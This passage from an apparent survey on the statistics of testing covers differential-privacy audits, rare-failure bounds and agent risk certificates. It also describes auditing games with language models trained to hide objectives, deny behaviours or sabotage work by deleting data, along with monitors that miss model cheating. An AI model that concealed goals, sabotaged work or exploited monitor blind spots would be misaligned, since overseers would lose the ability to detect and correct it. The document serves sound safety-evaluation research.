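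Differential privacy allows this kind of leak with probability up to δ. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) describes an algorithm that outputs a unique identifier for its database with probability δ and a constant otherwise. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0, and so does All or Nothing if p is at most δ. For VaultGemma, δ is about one in nine billion. A proof can establish a figure that small, but checking it by experiment would take more training runs than is feasible.

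Privacy auditors therefore face the same problem as a tester looking for a one-in-a-million failure. Canaries efficiently measure a leak that occurs in every training run, but they don't make it easier to find a catastrophic failure that occurs in very few runs.

Keinan and colleagues prove that the three effects together explain the whole gap between the best accuracy a one-run audit can achieve and the accuracy that ε permits. An audit can approach the true ε only if the number of records with near-worst-case exposure keeps growing as the auditor adds canaries. This holds for algorithms that process each record separately, such as the coin-flip survey.

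Better audit design can reduce interference between canaries, but accepting some interference can also improve the bound. In a small simulation of DP-SGD with a proven ε of 2, each canary was a gradient that affected a single parameter. The average bound rose from 0.49 when every canary had its own parameter to 0.62 when eight shared each one, because the gain from having more canaries to choose among outweighed the added interference. Keinan and colleagues also tried an adaptive audit, which reveals the right answer after each guess so that the auditor can subtract the effects of earlier canaries before guessing the next. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive one kept improving.

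### Why black-box testing cannot verify privacy

An audit with many runs avoids these limits in principle. If it uses the worst pair of datasets and the best guessing rule, its lower bound converges to the true ε as the number of runs grows. Gilbert and McMillan examined what an audit can establish with a finite number of runs.

Their verifier can run an algorithm on any database, as often as needed, and observe the random output. It must accept algorithms that satisfy the claimed guarantee and reject those that clearly violate it, each with probability at least two-thirds. They proved that no finite number of runs is enough for pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, if the verifier has no other information about the algorithm.

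The proof uses two algorithms that behave almost identically. Both nearly always give the same harmless output. Each has one rare alternative output, whose probability depends on the database:

| | Probability with database 0 | Probability with database 1 | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private algorithm | e^−21 | e^−20 | 1 |
| Leaky algorithm | e^−21 | e^−40 | 19 |

These numbers are one instance of a general construction. The rare output never has a probability above one in 485 million, so a verifier who makes a few thousand runs will almost certainly see only the harmless output from both algorithms. Making the rare output even rarer increases both the leaky algorithm's ε and the number of runs needed to tell the two algorithms apart, so for any fixed number of runs, the construction gives a pair that the verifier can't reliably distinguish.

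Allowing a positive δ makes verification possible but not practical. The number of runs needed per database grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the error in δ that the verifier will accept. If δ is 10⁻⁸ and the acceptable error is about the same size, the verifier needs around 10¹⁶ runs. Gilbert and McMillan also showed that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a given number of runs is enough to verify a guarantee, then for any algorithm that clearly violates the guarantee, the same number is enough to tell some pair of neighboring databases apart.

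*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise proves that estimating ε from outputs alone is impossible without assumptions about the algorithm. Even an untrusted description of the algorithm makes the task easier, because checking a stated distribution takes fewer samples than learning an unknown one. But *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) cites a proof that, even when an algorithm is fully specified, deciding whether it is differentially private is computationally intractable in the worst case.

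These results concern arbitrary algorithms, including ones built to deceive the verifier. DP-SGD has a known structure, so audits of it can come close to the proven value. Still, *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) advises developers to base their confidence on the mathematical argument rather than on tests.

### When the measurement exceeds the proof

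Sometimes the measured lower bound on privacy loss is higher than the proven upper bound. If the audit's statistics are sound, either the code does not implement the algorithm, the proof is wrong, or the proof and the audit concern different things. The missing noise in Backpropagation Clipping was an error in the code.

Tighter audits catch more of such errors. Nasr and colleagues planted several in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27. When they made the noise slightly too small, their method detected the violation at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17. In another test, they drew the noise from a random number generator with only 100 possible starting values, and two of the older methods missed the error. A similar mistake had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a widely used machine-learning library.

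Cebere and colleagues found their 13 violations in open-source libraries by looking inside the programs. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every component that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighboring dataset with the same random numbers, but substitutes the recorded outputs for those components' new ones. The rest of the program should behave identically, since it may depend on the private data only through those outputs. Any difference means the program used private data without the required noise.

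The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding component in the two runs. In one demonstration, a program counts the records, doubles the count, and adds noise suited to a query sensitivity of 1. Adding a record changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is half as large as it should be. The tool finds this error in two runs and identifies the faulty call. A black-box audit would need many samples to detect the error and could not show which call caused it.

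The 12 libraries included Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. Test tables of about 200 records were enough to find the errors. The count of 13 is a minimum, because the auditors stopped at the first error in each implementation. A clean result from the tool does not prove privacy, since it covers only the datasets and the path through the program that the developer tried.

An apparent violation can also come from a mismatch over what counts as a neighboring dataset. Some guarantees cover adding or removing a record, and others cover replacing one record with another. If each person can contribute at most C in magnitude to a sum, adding a record changes the sum by at most C, but replacing one can change it by 2C. Replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with ε = 4 for adding or removing a record may have an ε as high as 8 for replacing one. An auditor who swaps records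 and measures an ε of 6 has therefore not found a bug, but anyone who thought the guarantee of 4 covered replacement has less protection than they assumed.

A more fundamental mismatch may affect DP-SGD itself. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the standard analysis leaves out a step. The proofs cover the sum of the clipped gradients with noise added, but most implementations then divide that sum by a batch size.

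Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless, but some implementations divide by the number of records in the batch, and others by the expected number, calculated from the size of the dataset. Adding a record can increase either number. The division then shrinks the noise slightly more, so the amount of noise helps reveal whether the record is present.

This clue is too small to detect in a single parameter, but every parameter receives its own random noise, so an attacker who sees the whole update can estimate the noise level very precisely. For a batch of 1,000 records, one more record shrinks the noise by about 0.1%. By a rough calculation, an attacker can detect that change in a single step when the model has around a million parameters. Wang and colleagues find that the guarantee therefore weakens as models get larger. In some of the settings they analyze, an attacker who identifies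 half of the members has a false positive rate below 20%, while the earlier analysis put it above 40%.

They also audited single training steps in four published methods, three of which use Opacus, and in all four measured more leakage than the standard bound permits. These audits used small datasets, where a single record changes the divisor most, because tight audits of realistically large models take too much computation on large ones. How much the effect matters for large datasets is disputed. An earlier bug report to Opacus suggested that the standard bound remains nearly correct there for the current code, while Wang and colleagues calculate that the real guarantee can be significantly weaker.

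Many earlier audits had found no violation in DP-SGD, but most of them examined the noisy sum without the division, as the proofs did. An audit that relies on the same simplifying assumption as the proof cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong.

### Defenses that looked private

Some privacy defenses have no proof, and their developers rely entirely on attacks to show that the defenses work. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five such defenses on CIFAR-10. One randomizes the confidence scores that a model reports. Another trains the final model only on synthetic images, to avoid training it on the private ones. They found about ten times as much leakage as a standard evaluation did.

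One reason was that standard evaluations average over the whole dataset. To measure how much averaging hides, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained without any defense on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified 4% of all training images. But for the most exposed image, it succeeded in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it. The most exposed images tend to be mislabeled or unusual, such as a boat on land. Averaged over the 500 most exposed images, the attack's success rate was only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

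An average can also improve because of irrelevant changes. Aerni and colleagues describe a variant of Name and Shame that always reveals whether one particular person is in the dataset and protects everyone else perfectly. Its average leakage falls as the dataset grows, but that person gains no privacy.

Training 20,000 models for each defense would have been impractical, so the evaluation used 64 models per defense and 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed examples. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels closely matched the most exposed image. But the right canary depends on the defense. A method that learns mainly from unlabeled images is barely affected by a wrong label, so mislabeled canaries would make it look safe.

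The attack must also fit the defense. Most membership attacks rely on the model's confidence scores, so a defense can defeat them by scrambling those scores without removing the information about membership. An attacker can instead use only the predicted label, which such a defense leaves unchanged. Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks are the best possible, so the five defenses may leak even more than they found.

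They also compared the five defenses with DP-SGD, adding so little noise that its proven ε exceeded 100 million, which is meaningless as a guarantee. At similar accuracy, DP-SGD still had the lowest measured leakage. That result, too, depends on how good the attack on DP-SGD was. Low measured leakage means little without evidence that the same test would have detected a larger leak, and the original evaluations of the five defenses had no such evidence.

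## How many clean tests show that a behavior is rare?

Failed attacks put no upper limit on ε, but random tests that turn up no failures do put one on a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution, and a tester draws n inputs independently from it. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the whole record is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

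(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions its use in emergency medicine, where doctors need to put an upper bound on the risk of complications they have not yet seen.

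| Failure rate to certify | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | Failures per day still allowed at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

After 30 million clean tests, a service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail 100 times a day. Certifying a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 6.9/n.

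Even models that meet the target often fail such a test. With 3,000 tests and a target of one failure in 1,000 queries, a model that fails once in 2,000 queries has only a 22% chance of showing no failures. To have a 90% chance, it must fail only about once in 30,000 queries. If one failure occurs in the 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.16%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how far a clean record should shift someone's beliefs, using AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, as the example. A clean record on all 520 puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, though only for prompts like those in the benchmark. If a developer claims to have halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a clean record is substantial evidence for the claim, because it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even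 a record with one harmful answer favors the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average. But if the claimed reduction is from 0.1% to 0.05%, a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record less than doubles the odds in favor of a claimed halving if the original rate was below about one in 72,000.

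### Why a privacy audit has no such limit

The tester does not need to know which inputs cause failures. If one in a thousand inputs causes a failure, each random draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, whether the failures are scattered widely or all concern a single topic. A privacy auditor has no comparable distribution of inputs to draw from, because ε describes a worst case.

An event too rare to appear in the tests can change ε without limit, but it can raise the failure rate only by its own probability. In Gilbert and McMillan's pair of algorithms, the output that separated an ε of 1 from an ε of 19 never had a probability above one in 485 million. If that output were an unsafe action, it would add at most one in 485 million to the failure rate.

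### Exact limits and Hoeffding's inequality

The rule of three comes from the exact binomial calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, another common tool, gives a much weaker result for rare events. It applies to the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, the true average exceeds the observed one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2n).

For 3,000 clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% from the exact calculation. Its bound is looser because it must hold even for measurements that vary as much as possible, such as a coin that lands heads half the time, whereas test results hardly vary when failures are rare. Its margin also shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so certifying a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million clean tests instead of 3,000.

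In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure for AI systems that relies on Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and describe the disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer would then have to show by testing that the system stays below that rate. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognize pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. They borrow the acceptable rate from aviation, 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, and note that the inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take 73,000 years at a million tests per second. The exact calculation requires 4.6 billion clean tests, which would take 77 minutes at the same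 speed.

The proposed method does more than count failures. For each image, it generates random disturbances and records the network's confidence in its best wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and calculates the probability of an error from the curve's tail. It uses Hoeffding's inequality only when averaging over images. The curve can yield a probability of 10⁻⁹ for one image without a billion trials, but this is reliable only if the scores follow the curve that far out. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often don't when the method is applied to language models with typing errors as the disturbances. They report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in an exhaustive check. That is accurate enough for the failure rates of 5% to 6% in that check, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the 10⁻⁹ rate they want to certify.

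*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and the behavior to check. One program draws three related harmful questions, puts them to a model in a single conversation, and counts the conversation as safe only if a judge model approves all three answers. The tester selects the statistical method with a keyword, and the options include Clopper-Pearson limits and Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when the judge returns a score instead of a yes or no, but for 3,000 clean yes-or-no tests it would give a certified limit 22 times as high as the Clopper-Pearson limit.

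The choice matters less for the failures that Chaudhary and colleagues report, because those failures are common. For example, they found with 95% confidence that a small Qwen model reveals private email information at least 24% of the time when prompts are drawn from an adversarial distribution.

### The objection from software reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

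Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, a failure takes an average of 10¹⁰ hours of testing to appear, which is about 1.14 million years with one test unit or 114 years with 10,000. For software that processes ten inputs per second, that probability amounts to a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

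Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure rates of an experimental program after each of its first bug fixes. They estimated that reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, each repair also weakens the existing evidence, because it may introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it did not. Retraining a language model after a failed test raises the same problem.

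Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After seeing the system run for t hours without a failure, this person should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of a further s hours without failure is t/(t + s). By this formula, a model that has passed a million tests has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through its next billion queries without a failure. Testers can justify a stronger prediction only if they had good reasons to expect high reliability before the test began.

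What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Testing can still be enough if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they had proposed a fixed numerical limit.

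Chatbots are much easier to test in bulk than flight controllers. A company that answers a billion queries a day could run 30 million test queries using about 43 minutes of its capacity. Agents are harder to test this way. If each run takes an hour, 30 million runs take about 3,400 years, or about four months on 10,000 parallel copies. Littlewood and Strigini note in the retrospective that large simulated tests also shift doubt to the software that runs the tests and to whatever decides if each output is correct, because the result depends on both. For a language model, the grader decides this, and every failure it misses counts as a clean test.

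Another reply is to reduce the number of inputs that need testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random testing with symbolic analysis, which can prove that a program behaves correctly on whole groups of inputs at once. If the analysis proves the program correct on 99.9% of the input distribution, a tester needs about three million clean runs on the remaining 0.1% to certify a rate of one in a billion, instead of three billion. This works for ordinary programs, but Levy and Perl note that the corresponding proofs are out of reach for large neural networks, as do Chaudhary and colleagues.

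Reliability researchers also use evidence about how engineers built the software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from the probability that a program has no faults. A fault-free program never fails, so an assessor who is 99% sure that a program is fault-free can be at least 99% sure that it will run without failure over any period. This argument is hard to apply to a language model that samples its answers because, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* observes, the probability that such a model produces harmful output is rarely exactly zero.

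Conservative Bayesian methods require the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The assessor then derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses this approach to calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. The approach prevents overoptimistic claims, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence.

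### Agents that can try again

Dangerous tasks that an agent might carry out, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, usually have several steps. Agents rarely complete a whole task, so testers may divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Phuong and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone.

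In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use such a record to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt here means one try at one milestone.

If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, the chance that all 40 test runs fail is (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%, so 40 failures cannot rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Unequal rates that make 40 failures equally likely would give a lower chance.

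Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so that it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end at any of B − 3 points, and the probability of completing the task is therefore at most

(B − 3) × 0.088⁴.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof avoids some of the slack in this formula and extends the certificate to 185 attempts.

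Now suppose that the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so that it finishes after four successes, however many failures come between them. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same clean record therefore certifies only ten attempts. Given 169 attempts, an agent with this success rate would almost certainly complete the task.

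For a four-milestone task, the number of tests needed also grows with only the fourth root of the number of attempts if a failure erases all progress, but in direct proportion to the number of attempts if progress is kept. To certify a completion risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean responses if failures erase everything and 16 million if progress is kept. Tasks with checkpoints at only some of the milestones fall in between. Many agents work with files, notes and accounts that survive a failed step, so a tester who wrongly assumes a full reset can greatly underestimate the risk.

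The certificates also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and that its chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The tests do not check the second assumption, and real situations may differ from the prepared ones.

### Failures that share a cause

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a small example to show why the assumption has to hold after every possible history. An agent gets two attempts at a task with two milestones and keeps its progress between attempts. A hidden factor, such as whether the network that the agent is attacking has a particular unpatched flaw, stays the same throughout the campaign. With probability r it makes every attempt succeed, and otherwise every attempt fails.

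Testing each milestone separately, in a fresh campaign each time, correctly gives a success rate of r for each. Multiplying the two rates, as if the attempts were independent, gives a completion risk of r². The true risk is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 1%, the calculation gives one in 10,000, while the true risk is one in 100. Running more separate tests of each milestone does not reveal the mistake. The tester has to run both steps in the same campaign and check whether the successes occur together.

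For the task with four milestones, a shared cause could make passing all four in a row as likely as passing the least likely one. The upper bound on that chance from the 40 failed test runs would then be 8.8% instead of 0.006%.

Software engineers faced the same difficulty in building reliable systems from several less reliable programs. In such a system, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli recount that Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version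 fail is more likely to make another fail. The same reasoning applies to an AI model with a monitor that checks its actions. If the model misbehaves on one request in a thousand and the monitor misses problems on one request in a thousand, both failures could happen together on as many as one request in a thousand.

A long clean record does not show that software versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate one joint failure in 10 billion hours, a rate 1,000 times too low.

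Clustered failures also make a clean record less informative, because the rule of three assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two parameters, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. If tests are independent, a system that fails on 1% of its inputs has a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. If 99% of its failures are followed by another failure, that chance rises to 96%, because the failures come in long runs separated by even longer gaps, and the whole test can easily fall within one gap.

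For language models, a tester can avoid much of this by drawing each prompt independently and running each test in isolation. Chaudhary and colleagues make this a condition of their certificates. No tool may reuse a cached response or change between tests, and a judge model must start a new session each time. Salako and Zhao offer a method for when some doubt about independence remains. The assessor states how likely the test results are to be correlated, and the method returns the lowest confidence in the claimed failure rate consistent with that doubt. They applied it to the protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

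## Would the audit have noticed the behavior if it had been there?

A grader that never flagged anything would give any model a clean record. So to interpret a clean record, a tester has to know the audit's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it detects. The obvious way to measure it is to plant some cases and count how many the audit finds.

Software engineers have used this idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding programs with deliberate faults. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural faults. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have also found about 80% of the natural faults, so the program had about 50 natural faults and about ten remain. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and counting the tags in the next catch.

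The estimate depends heavily on the planted and natural faults being equally hard to find. If the planted faults were twice as easy to find, the testers have found only 40% of the natural ones, and 60 remain. Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, avoids this assumption by measuring only the tests. Engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many of the altered copies the tests detect.

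Testers of AI models can plant known bad outputs in the material a grader reads, but this tests only the grader. To test the whole audit, they can train a model to have a hidden behavior and ask auditors to find it.

A tester can also check whether an audit would have caught a failure that has already happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that their audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this limited evidence of sensitivity, since it rests on one fairly common behavior. One detection out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the sensitivity is at least 5%.

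### How missed cases raise the limit

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, checked a monitor that looks for models cheating on evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating cases people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat their counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some. A lower bound can show that models cheat, but certifying that a behavior is rare requires an upper bound that allows for missed cases.

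Let p be the failure rate and s the grader's sensitivity, and assume for now that the grader raises no false alarms. Each test produces a flag with probability sp, so n tests all come back clean with probability (1 − sp)^n. A clean record therefore puts an upper limit on sp, which the tester has to divide by s to get a limit on p.

The tester doesn't know s exactly either. Suppose a model passes 100,000 tests, and the grader detects 45 of 50 planted cases. To get 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow each of the two measurements a 2.5% chance of error:

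- The clean record gives sp ≤ 3.7 per 100,000.
- The Clopper-Pearson limit for 45 out of 50 gives s ≥ 78%.
- Together they give p ≤ 3.7 / 0.78 ≈ 4.7 per 100,000.

If the grader were known to be perfect, the tester could have applied the whole 5% to the clean record and reported 3.0. The table repeats the calculation for other results, always with 100,000 clean tests.

| Planted cases detected | Sensitivity is at least | Upper limit on the failure rate, per 100,000 |
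|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 4.0 |
| 45 of 50 | 78% | 4.7 |
| 9 of 10 | 55% | 6.6 |
| 11 of 50 | 12% | 32 |

Catching nine of ten planted failures gives a higher limit than catching 45 of 50, even though the share is the same, because ten cases measure the grader's detection rate less precisely. Planting more cases can lower the limit, but if the grader really detects 90% of failures, the limit cannot fall below 4.1 without more clean tests.

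The correction is easy as long as the planted cases resemble the real ones. If a grader catches 90% of blatant failures and 10% of subtle ones, and real failures are split evenly between the two, its true sensitivity is 50%. A tester who planted only blatant cases would measure 90% and report a limit that is too low by a factor of 1.8. No confidence interval accounts for this error, because the interval applies only to the kind of case the tester planted.

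### How false alarms hide a rare failure

Graders also flag harmless outputs. Suppose a grader flags one harmless output in a thousand, and the model fails once in 100,000 tests. A million tests would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real failures. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, so an auditor couldn't detect the 10 real failures from the total number of flags.

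If the tester knew the false alarm rate f, they could subtract it. The expected share of flagged outputs is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

But when the model rarely behaves unsafely, a small error in the estimate of the grader's false-positive rate, f, can be larger than the rate of unsafe behavior, p. To estimate f to within one in 100,000, the tester would have to run the grader on about 10 million outputs already known to be harmless, and would need a better grader to know that they are harmless.

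To remove false alarms, a person or a stronger model can review the flagged outputs, about 1,010 in this example instead of a million. But the reviewer can also dismiss real failures. If flagging and review each catch 90% of the failures that reach them, together they catch 81%.

A clean record rules out a high false alarm rate on the outputs tested. A grader that wrongly flagged one output in a thousand would almost never pass 100,000 in a row. However, a tester can reduce false alarms by making the grader require stronger evidence before flagging an output, and this usually lowers its sensitivity. The tester should therefore measure sensitivity after the last adjustment, on planted cases not used to tune the grader, just as a privacy auditor fixes the threshold before looking at the data used for the bound.

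### Auditing games

A grader test starts with a bad output, but in an actual audit someone first has to get the model to produce one. Auditing games test both eliciting the bad output and recognizing it. One group trains a model with a known problem, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the problem is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four auditing teams discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data. Three successes in four attempts support a detection rate of at least 25%, with 95% confidence, if the four teams are treated as equivalent trials despite their different access.

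Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. According to its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone solved the same game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The developers had used that game to improve the agent, so these figures may be unrepresentative. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations for people to review, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors.

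*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from sample conversations, and others from fictional documents describing a model that behaves this way. Many then revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again using two methods.

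The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text.

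Detection depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average detection rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of suppressing confessions, but 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. On the latter models, most tools made the agent slightly worse.

Detection also depended on the behavior. Using conversation alone, the agent detected excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17. When it also received summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, it detected the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. A single sensitivity figure for the audit therefore depends on the mix of behaviors in the benchmark. Repeating each investigation 16 times gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent detects those 14 behaviors, but doesn't measure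 how often it would detect others.

The AuditBench score also ignores false alarms, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models for comparison in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. Two other models had no sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

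The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The grader had flagged almost all the incriminating conversations. The agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Testing the grader alone would not have revealed this loss, so a tester who relies on the final report should plant cases early enough to pass through every stage.

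Even three detections out of three support only the claim that the detection rate is at least 37%. Detection rates from auditing games also can't replace s in the formula for the failure rate, because they measure the chance that an investigation identifies a behavior somewhere in a model, while s is the chance that a grader flags one bad output.

An auditor can instead use game results to update a belief about whether a model has the behavior at all. Suppose the auditor initially gives this a 10% chance and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects the behavior 58% of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the detection rate is 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

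### Whether planted behaviors are easier to find

All these figures apply to natural behaviors only if those are about as hard to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviors may be easier to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal activity, while a natural problem may be more diffuse.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They taught small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. Then they tried to discover the quirks with activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

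The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, and 16.3% of the time when a different model learned the quirk by imitating one of these. The most realistic method mixed the examples into a normal stage of the model's original training, and the oracles then identified the quirk 10.8% of the time. All the models expressed their quirks about equally often, so how a model acquired a behavior can affect how easy it is to detect.

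Realism can also make detection easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behavior often damages a model's general abilities, leaving it repetitive or unable to explain its answers. They reexamined 19 models from the same collection with the logit lens, which translates internal activity into likely next words. The lens revealed the planted behavior more clearly in models that had kept more of their original knowledge and fluency (a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test). Artifacts of planting can make a behavior easier or harder to find depending on the tool, so a tester can't correct for them by lowering the measured detection rate by a fixed amount.

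Natural behaviors would be the best test cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests some. Its method briefly trains a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behavior, on the theory that a model will learn the behavior faster if it already has the tendency.

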